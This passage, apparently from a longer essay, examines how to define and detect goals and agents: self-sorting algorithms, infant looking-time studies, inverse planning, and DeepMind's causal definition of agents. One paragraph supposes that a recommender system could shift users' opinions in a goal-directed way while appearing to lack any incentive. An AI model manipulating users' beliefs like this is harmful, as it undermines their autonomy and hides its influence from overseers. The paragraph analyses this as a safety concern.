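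Levin proposes ranking systems by how well they can reach the same end by different means, an idea of intelligence he takes from James. The ranking covers cells and machines as well as animals, whatever they are made of, and a system ranks higher if it can cope with more kinds of obstacle. He uses "goal" to mean only a state that a system can often reach despite various obstacles, so the system need not know what its goal is.

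### Numbers that sort themselves

Researchers don't fully understand how a tadpole repairs its face, so a critic can always suggest a hidden mechanism. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, therefore looked for detours in a system with nothing hidden. Sorting algorithms are short procedures for putting a list in order. Normally one program rearranges the whole list, but Zhang and colleagues made each number a "cell" that follows its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller.

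They then "froze" some cells so that these no longer moved themselves. They measured progress by the share of cells in the right order relative to their left neighbour. Sometimes this share fell before rising further, which they called delayed gratification and compared to walking away from a goal to get round an obstacle. They scored it as the size of the rise minus the size of the fall, divided by the size of the fall.

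Anything that wanders at random will sometimes move away from its goal, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the score depended on the number of frozen cells. For bubble sort, it rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. For insertion sort, where a cell moves only to the left, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. Since nobody had programmed the cells to notice or avoid frozen ones, Zhang and colleagues took the increases as a sign of problem-solving that emerges from simple rules.

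But most of the effect appears even without an obstacle, and sorting a row of four numbers shows why. Each step in this table is one bubble-sort swap.

| Row | Neighbouring pairs in order | Pairs out of order, neighbours or not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The number of neighbours in order falls by one and then rises by two, which gives a score of (2 − 1) ÷ 1 = 1. Yet there was no obstacle, and every swap was an improvement, because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always reduces the number of misordered pairs (last column) by one. Frozen cells can prevent some swaps, but they never make a swap increase that number. Measured by misordered pairs, bubble sort and insertion sort never move away from their goal, however many cells are frozen, so the apparent detour comes from counting neighbours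 in order instead.

Bubble sort can't move numbers past an immovable cell either, because each number can swap only with its neighbours. With one such cell, the rows ended with an average of 1.91 places where a number was smaller than the one before it. We would expect about two if the numbers on each side were sorted separately, with one break just before the immovable cell and one just after it. The large numbers on the left stay pressed against the cell, much as James's filings pressed against the card. In selection sort, numbers can swap across any distance, and the average was 1.0, as if only the immovable cell was out of place.

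The study does show that self-sorting rows tolerate damage better than the traditional versions. For example, if other cells can push a frozen cell aside, bubble sort with one frozen cell still sorts the whole row, because either of two neighbours can start a swap. This is a simple kind of persistence, and it doesn't depend on the delayed gratification score.

### How far "goal" can stretch

One objection to Levin's definition of a goal, which Nagel would have recognised, is that it covers too much. A marble has some ability to reach the bottom of its bowl despite being pushed. López-Díaz and Gershenson's argument that returning to a preferred state is too weak a test also applies. A list of numbers is no worse off if it stays out of order, and sorted order is a standard the programmer chose. Their objection has less force against the tadpoles, since a tadpole with a badly malformed mouth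 may be unable to feed.

Zhang and colleagues sometimes go beyond even their own definition. When they mixed cells that followed different rules, cells with the same rule tended to cluster for a while, although none could detect another's rule. In a mixture of bubble-sort and selection-sort cells, the share of cells next to one of their own kind rose from 0.5 to a peak of 0.72. In a control where both kinds followed the same rule, it reached 0.65. They suggest the clustering may happen because selection-sort cells reach their places sooner. Yet they write that such behaviours can "aim for a specific parameter value". To show that the clusters are a goal in Levin's sense, someone would have to break them up and see whether the share of like neighbours returned to that value.

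Levin answers the general objection by denying that there is a sharp line between things with goals and things without them. Evolution and embryonic development both lead gradually from simple chemistry to animals with minds, so he expects simple forms of goal-seeking along the way. He also thinks we are poor at recognising intelligence in unfamiliar settings, and that knowing a system's parts can mislead us into thinking we know what it can do. He proposes experimenting on such systems instead of deciding in advance what they can do. He hopes this will have practical uses, such as getting tissues to repair injuries and birth defects.

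This is a fair defence of using "goal" for simple systems, provided that nobody takes the word to imply foresight or feeling. It doesn't support the claim about detours in sorting, which fails by Levin's own standard of ranking systems by the obstacles they can get past. The slime mould ranks above bubble sort by that standard, because it escapes from its trap while the numbers in bubble sort stay on their own side of an immovable cell.

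## Infants watching a ball jump a barrier

Infants seem to look for goals before they can talk. They appear to expect an agent to change its route when its circumstances change, much as James expected Romeo to.

Psychologists study these expectations by measuring how long infants look at events. An experimenter shows an infant the same event repeatedly, ending each showing when the infant looks away, typically for two seconds. The infant looks for less and less time, which psychologists call habituation. By one common standard, an infant has habituated when its total looking time over the last three showings is at most half its total over the first three. The experimenter then shows one new event that fits the expectation under test and another that violates it. If infants look longer at the event that violates the expectation, this suggests that it surprised them.

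### The barrier disappears

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants an animation of a small disc that jumped over a barrier and touched a larger disc. Once the infants had habituated, the experimenters removed the barrier. The small disc then either made the same jump or moved straight to the larger disc.

The infants looked longer at the old jump than at the straight path. If they just liked looking at new things, they should have looked longer at the straight path, which they had never seen before. *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001) later reported that the straight path did not revive the infants' interest at all.

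To test whether infants simply find a jump more fun to watch, the experimenters showed a control group the same jump with nothing in the way from the beginning. These infants later looked equally long at the jump and the straight path. Gergely and his co-authors inferred that the first group had understood the jump as an efficient way to reach the larger disc, and so expected the small disc to take the shorter route when it became available. The control group had no reason to expect this because they had never seen the disc move efficiently.

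In these early experiments, nine-month-olds responded like the twelve-month-olds, but six-month-olds did not. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) later reviewed experiments of this kind with infants as young as six months.

### Goals without beliefs

The title of the 1995 paper refers to Dennett's intentional stance, which involves attributing beliefs and desires. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, thought the experiment showed only that infants attribute goals. When a target turns left, they argued, an infant can expect a ball following it to turn left too, without supposing that the ball believes anything.

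Premack and Premack also objected to making efficiency a condition for having a goal, since nothing could then pursue a goal inefficiently. They imagined a ball that does two flips while clearing a hill, and a little man who cleans his glasses as he walks and doesn't look where he is going. Both presumably have a destination, but Premack and Premack said no theory could predict whether an infant would think so.

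In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998), two of the original experimenters dropped the claim about beliefs but kept the one about efficiency. We can say that a chicken crossed the road to get to the other side, or because it wanted to be there. The first explanation mentions only the outcome, and Csibra and Gergely argued that infants need nothing more to predict what the disc will do. They called this way of explaining actions the teleological stance.

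The two explanations make different predictions when an agent is mistaken. If the small disc had been facing away when the barrier disappeared, an infant who attributes beliefs should expect it to jump anyway, while one who considers only the goal and the actual obstacles should expect the straight path. The 1995 experiment included no such case, so it can't show that infants attribute beliefs.

### The bear or the place on the left

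In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward tested whether infants can tell which goal a person has, using a method described in Woo (2023), *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*. Suppose an infant repeatedly sees a person reach for a bear on the left and ignore a ball on the right. The person might want the bear, or might just be reaching to the left. As with the two mice in the T-shaped maze, seeing more of the same behaviour can't show which.

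The experimenter then swaps the toys. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached to the old place for the ball than when she reached to the new place for the bear. They seem to have expected her to keep reaching for the bear. Many laboratories have since replicated this result. Three-month-olds usually look equally long at both reaches, but Woo reports that they can learn to treat either an object or a place as the goal.

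However, the older infants might merely have associated the hand with the bear. Woodward found that nine-month-olds did not respond the same way when an inanimate object replaced the arm, so repeatedly seeing something touch the bear is not enough to produce the response. But infants may also pay more attention to hands, which could explain the difference. A better reply comes from an experiment in which an agent reached two targets equally often.

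### What a jump is worth

In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Liu, Ullman and colleagues showed 80 infants an animated character that approached two others, called the square and the triangle here. To reach the square, the character jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The square and the triangle then stood on level ground, equally far from the character, and it went to one of them. Some infants saw ramps or gaps instead of barriers.

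| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when the character chose the square | Looking time when it chose the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps of different steepness | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps of different widths | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

In all three versions, the infants looked longer when the character chose the target it had made less effort to reach. Liu and colleagues explain this by assuming that agents maximise reward minus effort. If the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, and the character jumps only when the reward exceeds the effort, then the square is worth between 1 and 2 units and the triangle between 2 and 3.

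This calculation depends on the refusals. If we saw only the successful jumps, we couldn't tell which target the character preferred, because it might have been willing to jump the high barrier for the square too. Each refusal shows what the character would do if reaching the target took more effort.

The ramps and gaps help exclude simpler rules. With barriers alone, infants might have expected the character to prefer whichever goal it had risen higher to reach, but it jumped to the same height over every gap. Liu and colleagues conclude that infants have a general notion of cost. They leave open whether this notion is of effort or of physical force, and whether infants also count costs such as danger.

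### Working backwards from the path

Planning starts with a goal and a situation and arrives at an action. Liu and colleagues suggest that infants also reverse this process, starting with the action and working out the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, expressed the idea using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path, situation) ∝ P(path | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

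Once we have seen the path, the probability of a goal depends on how probable the goal was beforehand and how likely an agent with that goal would be to take that path. Baker and colleagues assumed that agents usually take the route that requires the least effort but sometimes make mistakes, and that mistakes are rarer the more effort they waste.

For example, suppose a dot starts on the floor and can fly in any direction. Goal B is on the floor 8 metres to the right, and goal A is 6 metres above B. There may also be a wall 3 metres high halfway between the start and B. The dot can first fly diagonally to the top of the wall (or to the same point in the air if there is no wall), or it can first move along the floor to the halfway point. The top of the wall is 5 metres from the start and from each goal.

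With the wall in place, the journey to either goal is 10 metres if the dot flies up first and 12 metres if it goes along the floor first, because it then has to climb the wall. Without the wall, the floor route is only 8 metres to B and about 11.2 metres to A. If each extra metre makes a route about 2.7 times less likely, the probability that the dot flies up first is as follows.

| What the dot is doing | With the wall | Without the wall |
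|---|---|---|
| Heading for B | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Heading for A | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Choosing a route at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a wall, the dot's upward movement favours "heading for B" over "choosing at random" by 0.88 to 0.50. Without the wall, the same movement favours "choosing at random" by about four to one. If the dot later turns down towards B, its path is a sensible route there only if it had a wall to get over. Without a wall, we would have to suppose that the dot made a mistake, changed its mind or wanted something at the top.

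The wall also affects whether we can tell the two goals apart. With the wall, a dot heading for either goal would fly up, so seeing it fly up leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. Without the wall, flying up favours A by more than six to one.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 adults, who watched dots move through simple mazes and rated how likely each of three goals was. When a dot went round a wall with a gap in it, people thought it less likely to be heading for the goal just beyond the gap. Baker and colleagues describe this as a counterfactual inference, because a dot with that goal would have gone through the gap.

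The best model allowed goals to change occasionally, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings. A simple rule, that a dot's goal is whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. The two differed mainly when the latest steps were ambiguous. In some of these cases, people rated one goal nearly twice as likely as another because of the dot's earlier route, which the simple rule ignores. When people judged what a dot's goal had been earlier in its journey, the correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule.

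The participants did not have to decide whether the dots were agents, because the experimenters had told them that the dots were intelligent aliens. To detect agency with inverse planning, we would also need hypotheses in which there is no goal, such as the one in the last row of the table.

### Surprise or just novelty

Critics have long suspected that infants in these experiments are responding to colour, brightness or movement, or that researchers are overinterpreting small, noisy samples. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 experiments on how 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months understand objects and agents. On average, infants looked about 2.1 seconds, or 25 per cent, longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. They also looked about 1.7 seconds longer at expected events that were visually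 new than at the last familiar event.

Infants who habituated faster reacted more strongly to visual novelty but no more strongly to unexpected events. If surprise were only a reaction to visual novelty, they should have reacted more strongly to both. This is good evidence that something besides novelty affects how long infants look, though it doesn't show that the other factor is an idea of a goal.

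Kunin and colleagues found mixed evidence that researchers had left weak results unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the effect of unexpected events from 0.29 standard deviations to 0.17 by one method and 0.23 by another. Their analysis did not include the original experiments by Woodward or by Gergely and his co-authors. Pooling results also can't replace repeating one experiment with a very large group, because any flaw the pooled experiments share will remain in the average.

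Researchers can also answer the critics by measuring what infants do instead of how long they look. Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her using both hands to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 75 per cent of the infants who had seen her hands free used their own foreheads, compared with 27 per cent of the others.

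Gergely and colleagues suggest that the infants thought she would have used her hands if they had been free, unless her head worked better. About half of those who saw the blanket and did not copy her pointed at her, often smiling, which suggests that they remembered what she did with her head and had not been distracted by the blanket. The experiment included only 27 infants, so the result still needs support from larger experiments.

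### Darts that seem to chase

Infants' surprise at a jumping disc is evidence of how infants interpret its movement, but it doesn't show that the disc is an agent. The experimenters had fixed the disc's path in advance, and it made the same jump even after they removed the barrier. Adults' disposition to see agency doesn't prove that agency is present either.

In 2010 the psychologists Tao Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Brian Scholl described the wolfpack effect. When several darts move randomly about a screen but always point at the same disc, people feel that the darts are chasing it together. *The wolfpack effect* (Bownds, 2010) describes three comparison displays. In the first, each dart pointed at right angles to the line between it and the disc. In the second, each dart pointed the way it was moving, and in the third, plain discs replaced the darts.

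The illusion affects what people do. The magazine Yale Scientific describes a test in which people moved a disc around a screen and had to avoid all the darts. In some regions the darts pointed at the disc, and in others they were at right angles to it. The darts moved in the same way in both, so they were equally dangerous, but people spent less time where the darts pointed at the disc. The illusion also made people worse at spotting a shape that really was chasing something.

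*The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (Gao, Baker and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation. In its model, the visual system first searches the whole scene for simple features that suggest goal-directed movement, and a more selective process then works out what a few candidates intend. Darts that all point the same way might pass the first stage too easily.

These people were constantly intervening by moving the disc, not just watching. The darts turned to face the disc wherever it went, so the direction they pointed depended on it, but their movement across the screen did not. To expose the illusion, a viewer would have to move the disc and check whether the darts followed it, since a dart that only turns to face the disc will drift away from it as often as towards it.

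## A mouse on three squares and a causal definition of agents

Someone who moves the disc to see whether the darts follow it is doing a causal experiment. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, defined agents by how they would respond to such experiments. They proposed that an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation the system may observe.

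They contrast a firm with a rock. Suppose a firm with no costs sells 100 − 2P units at a price of P dollars, so it earns most by charging 25 dollars. If customers become more sensitive to price and buy only 100 − 4P units, the best price drops to 12.50 dollars, and a firm that finds this out will probably charge less. Suppose also that a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as anything could, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

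An observer who knew only the actual price and the actual rock could call each ideal for some purpose. The goal of "blocking the pipe", for example, perfectly summarises what the rock does. Kenton and colleagues therefore object to definitions based only on how well a goal summarises what a system actually does.

### Three squares of ice

Kenton and colleagues make their definition precise with a causal model, which is a set of variables with arrows showing which ones directly influence which others. In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. Getting the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, and missing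 it is worth 0.

The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its new position and whether it gets the cheese. An arrow runs from the choice to the position, and another from the position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each of these variables a *mechanism variable*, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for the position is the iciness of the floor, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

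If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by moving right when the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025), so its total chance is 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that cheese is on the right | Success after choosing right | Success after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
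| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Moving most of the cheese to the left makes left the better choice. Changing the ice so that it usually carries the mouse the wrong way has the same result, much as Hershberger's retreating cup reversed the effect of a chick's steps. With both changes, right is still the better choice.

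Suppose an experimenter changes only the cheese probability, from 0.9 to 0.1, and the mouse's policy changes from right to left. The experimenter can then draw an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy. If the policy also responds to the ice, the experimenter can draw another arrow from the ice mechanism. But an arrow may exist even if the policy doesn't respond to a particular change. If the cheese probability falls only to 0.6, choosing right still succeeds 55 per cent of the time, so a sensible mouse would still go right.

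### The mouse has to find out

These arrows seem to run backwards in time, because the mouse chooses before it gets any cheese. But the mouse plays the game repeatedly, so the cheese's usual location affected the results of earlier runs, and those results affect the mouse's policy now. The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy leaves out these steps.

The mouse must therefore have a chance to learn about the change. The experimenter has to keep the new cheese probability fixed, wait until the mouse's behaviour settles, and then measure its policy over many more runs. On the first run after the change, even an excellent learner would behave like a mouse acting from habit. If the mouse notices only whether it got the cheese, each failure after choosing right is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if the probability has changed as if it hasn't. A mouse that was 20 to 1 confident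 that nothing had changed would need four failures in a row before it had better reason to choose left.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of the definition that makes this condition explicit, based on what a system would do if it were "aware" that its decisions had different effects. The paper uses "aware" to describe how the system functions, so the word need not imply experience.

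The experiments with rats and levers fit this scheme well, since contingency degradation changes how food depends on pressing and devaluation changes how much the food is worth. But the devaluation test is meant to stop the rat from relearning by pressing, while Kenton and colleagues let the system relearn first. Even a model-free learner can adapt by relearning, and one of their examples is a program that repeatedly picks an option and adjusts its policy according to the reward. Their definition therefore counts as agents some systems that Heyes and Dickinson would say have no belief about what their actions cause.

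### Separating means from ends

The mouse responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, but it presumably doesn't value being in a particular square for its own sake. An experimenter can test this by making the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by giving the mouse cheese on half its runs wherever it ends up. Both choices then yield cheese half the time, however slippery the floor is. If the mouse no longer changes its policy when the ice changes, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

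This kind of cut can't remove the arrow from the cheese mechanism, because nothing in the model comes after getting the cheese. The experimenter can also cut the link from the mouse's choice to its position, by carrying the mouse to a random square regardless of its choice. If the mouse's policy then stops depending on where the cheese is, it had depended on that because the mouse's choice could affect whether it got the cheese.

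Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms *terminal* if it survives the cut after what might be valued but disappears with the cut after the possible decision. The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy is terminal, but the one from the ice mechanism isn't. If the mouse had liked the right-hand square for its view, it would still have responded to the ice when cheese no longer depended on its position, so the arrow from the ice mechanism would have been terminal too.

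### Two algorithms and a theorem

Kenton and colleagues turned these experiments into a general algorithm that tests every pair of variables. It holds all other variables fixed, changes one of the pair, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second changes too. It does the same with the mechanism variables and then uses the cuts to find the terminal arrows.

Another algorithm uses these arrows to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility, something valued for its own sake, if one runs out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the example, the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is neither. The algorithm finds no agent when rain wets a road and the wet road lengthens the stopping distance of cars, because no mechanism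 adapts to another.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the two algorithms together always identify the right decisions, utilities and agents, provided that five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What it means for the mouse |
|---|---|
| Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent | No other animal is working for the same utility |
| Agents always choose what is best for them, whatever the experimenter changes | The mouse goes left whenever left gives it a better chance |
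| Agents settle ties in a fixed way | The mouse doesn't switch when both choices are equally good |
| Only decisions have incoming terminal arrows | The ice doesn't adjust itself in order to get the mouse its cheese |
| The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way | The experimenter can make the mouse slip every time, or never |

No real mouse always makes the best choice, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover real mice. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions, sensible for any animal experiment, under which the procedure will find a decision, though it may also find decisions that aren't there. The model must include something the agent wants, or a step towards it, that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make a change that alters the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond.

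The procedure would also take a lot of work. The algorithm as written may have to test each pair of variables under every combination of values of the others. With ten two-valued variables, there are 90 ordered pairs and 256 combinations of the other eight variables, so it could need 23,040 comparisons. When a reader asked about computing time on an internet forum, one of the researchers guessed that it would grow with the square of the number of variables, which accounts for the number of pairs but not the combinations. The researcher added that the main value of the work is conceptual, because it helps to know what experiment would settle a question even if nobody can carry it out.

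Some AI researchers had proposed rewarding a system that recommends articles for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the system would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that whether this works depends on where the model came from. Suppose engineers fitted it to data on how people had responded to earlier recommendations. If people's opinions shifted differently, the model would then predict different clicks, and training would produce a different policy. The system might therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though it appears to have no incentive to do so in the usual diagram of ordinary variables.

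### Agents who want the same thing

Suppose a robot is helping a woman who knows what she wants, but the robot has to infer it from what she does. Both have the same utility, her satisfaction. The first algorithm still draws the correct arrows, but the second assigns all the decisions to one agent, because every decision connects to that shared utility.

The model cannot represent a change that one agent knows about and another doesn't, so we can't use it to separate the two by changing something and telling only the woman. Kenton and colleagues hope that a condition on what each agent remembers will help. In some cases, counting two people as one agent may not be far wrong, since they act much like one while carrying a piano downstairs together. But we would need a reason for counting them as one, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that early models of joint action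 typically assumed the conditions for collective agency instead of deriving them.

The algorithm can also miss an agent. A landlord might fine noisy tenants and give the money to charity. She gains nothing from collecting a fine, but she benefits from the policy because tenants who know about it keep quiet. The algorithm looks for a path from her action to something she values and finds none, so it doesn't identify her as an agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to get what they want through their policy's effects on others, and that the method doesn't yet cover this.

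### A thermostat and its designer

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known what the heater would do, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

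They reach a similar conclusion about programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, and engineers usually leave them fixed afterwards. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished network generally doesn't, because its policy can no longer change.

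Mouse A in the T-shaped maze is in the same position, since only a different history would have given it a different habit. In both cases, whether the system counts as an agent depends on whether we consider its history or only what guides it now.

However, including the creation process makes too many things count as agents. If bottles had wider necks, manufacturers would make wider caps, so Filan's bottle cap together with its designer also counts as an agent. The thermostat differs from the cap because it keeps a room warm by itself through frosts and open windows, but Kenton and colleagues' definition does not take this difference into account.

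*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead ignores a machine's history and looks for a decision problem that the machine could be solving, one in which the agent can't see everything that matters. But even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted this way, with actions that exist only in the interpretation. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem, which Kenton and colleagues avoid by requiring a policy that would actually change.

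The rats with severed spinal cords came to hold a leg bent when extending it brought a shock. The spinal cord changed how it controlled the leg because of what the leg's position caused. Surprisingly, it therefore fits the causal definition of an agent better than the thermostat does, and better than most of Hershberger's chicks did when they chased the retreating cup.

### A wall in sight and a change in the rules

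A network with a fixed policy can still change what it does. Suppose the mouse on the ice is a trained network that sees where the cheese is and always chooses that side. On the ordinary ice it succeeds 75 per cent of the time. When the cheese moves to the left, the network goes left and does just as well, with no change in its policy. If the ice changes so that it usually carries the network the wrong way, the same policy succeeds only 25 per cent of the time. A mouse that kept learning would start choosing the side without the cheese and get back to 75 per cent.

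A wall that the system can see is like the visible cheese, because a policy may already specify what to do when there is a wall ahead. Getting round the wall is therefore not enough to show agency by this definition. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which describes the framework that Kenton and colleagues adapted, distinguishes changes made before the players choose their policies from changes made afterwards. Players can adapt their policies only to the earlier changes, which alter mechanisms. Later changes set the value of an ordinary variable and leave the policy as it was.

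It isn't always clear which kind of change an experimenter has made. Tolman and Honzik's rats couldn't see the new barrier from the junction, so they had to run into it before they could take Path 3. One could say that they changed their policy at the junction, or that they followed a single policy all along, which covered what to do after meeting a barrier in the shared stretch.

The same ambiguity affects some networks with fixed weights. A language model controlling a character in a simulated world might detect that things now fall more slowly, reason about it and make the character jump differently. Its policy has changed if we define it as the way the character jumps at a given moment, but not if we define it as the fixed rule that turns everything the model has read so far into its next action. Under the first definition, the model seems to qualify as an agent without its training process.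 Kenton and colleagues said only that trained networks "in general" aren't agents, which allows for exceptions like this one.

Roman Leventov made a related point in replies to the forum post that announced *Discovering Agents*, arguing that no clear boundary separates ordinary variables from mechanisms and that people can change their policy in response to a single event. One of the researchers, answering a similar objection, said that repetition provides a natural way to separate the two. In the mouse's game, what happens on one run is an ordinary variable, and what stays the same from run to run is a mechanism. This works well for an experiment with separate runs, but less well for a person going about her life, where nothing separates one run from the next.

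Another reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The researcher answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. The researcher hoped to define "proper agents", which are agents in their own right because they can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again. That definition would exclude the bottle cap, and it seems closer to what most people mean by an agent.

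### Blueprints, thermometers and points of view

Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes. Their example is a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer and a manufacturer who then builds the thermometer.

| Variables in the model | What the algorithms label a decision | What they label a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
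| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The same applies to the rock in the pipe. If a plumber chose the rock to fit, a wider pipe would have meant a bigger rock. A model that includes the plumber's choice will label that choice as the decision, but a model that leaves it out will label the rock's size instead. That label doesn't make the rock an agent. We can infer from it only that something set the rock's size because of its effect on the water flow, and that we should look for whatever did so.

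The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail. In a training method called actor-critic, a program has one part, the critic, that predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, that takes the action with the highest prediction. A detailed model shows two agents, one choosing well-rated actions and one trying to predict accurately. A coarser model shows a single agent seeking reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues later specify in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024) that their method finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

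Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on an arbitrary choice of reference frame. An observer has to decide where the system ends, such as whether it includes a stick that a person is holding, and what counts as causing its own actions, having a meaningful goal and adapting. For example, a rule that gives a fixed response to each input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts. Kagan and colleagues object that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system.

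As in Dennett's reply about the thermostat, an observer is free to choose a frame, but the result of the experiment within that frame is an objective fact. Choosing different variables doesn't change which way the mouse goes. The three thermometer models don't contradict each other, because they describe different parts of the same process. The choice of variables also isn't entirely arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure and change every variable, including the mechanisms, and that fixing one variable should never make a value of another impossible.

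Leventov thought this advice undermined much of the paper, because modellers can imagine whatever mechanism they like if nobody can change it and we know it only through its effects. The objection is strongest for claims about evolution, since we can't rerun human evolution in a different world to see which reflexes appear. With a thermostat, we can ask the designers what they would have built for a heater that cools, or give them one and see what they build.

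*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) criticises this family of definitions for modelling agents from the outside, without explaining how they produce their actions. The criticism fits the mouse's arrows, which show that its policy depends on where the cheese tends to be but not how the mouse keeps track of it. A lookup table with an entry for every possible series of earlier runs would produce the same arrows. Anyone who thinks Block's machine lacks agency because of what is inside it will object to this definition for the same reason.

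An arrow is also either present or absent, so a mouse whose chance of choosing right drops from 0.90 to 0.89 when the cheese moves gets the same arrow as one that switches completely. In a follow-up post from 2023, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. A person adapts to cold quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. To see how well a mouse adapts, suppose that on the ice it chose each side half the time after the cheese moved. It would get the cheese on 50 per cent of runs, when the best choice would get it on 70 per cent. The shortfall of 20 percentage points measures how badly the mouse has adapted, but only if it wants cheese.

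## Scores of goal-directedness and the limits of watching

To measure how badly a mouse has adapted, we must already know that it wants cheese. Two other scores start from the behaviour and measure how well a goal predicts it. Both quantify Dennett's idea that an agent is something we can usefully predict by treating it as rational.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting how a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a "device", its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible devices. If the triangle is an "agent", it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes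 a shortest route there, with some mistakes.

The probability of the observed path is an average over all the devices under one hypothesis, and over all four goals and every rate of mistakes under the other. An observer who starts at even odds can divide one probability by the other to get the updated odds.

| What the triangle did | Better hypothesis | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
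| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path still favours the agent hypothesis, according to Orseau and colleagues because the blue balloon was hard to reach. Both hypotheses predicted the random path badly, and it counts as a device's only because the device hypothesis did slightly better and there was no third option.

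The result also depends on which agents we allow. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. "Device" was the better hypothesis when agents had to keep the same goal, but "agent" was much better when they could occasionally change goals.

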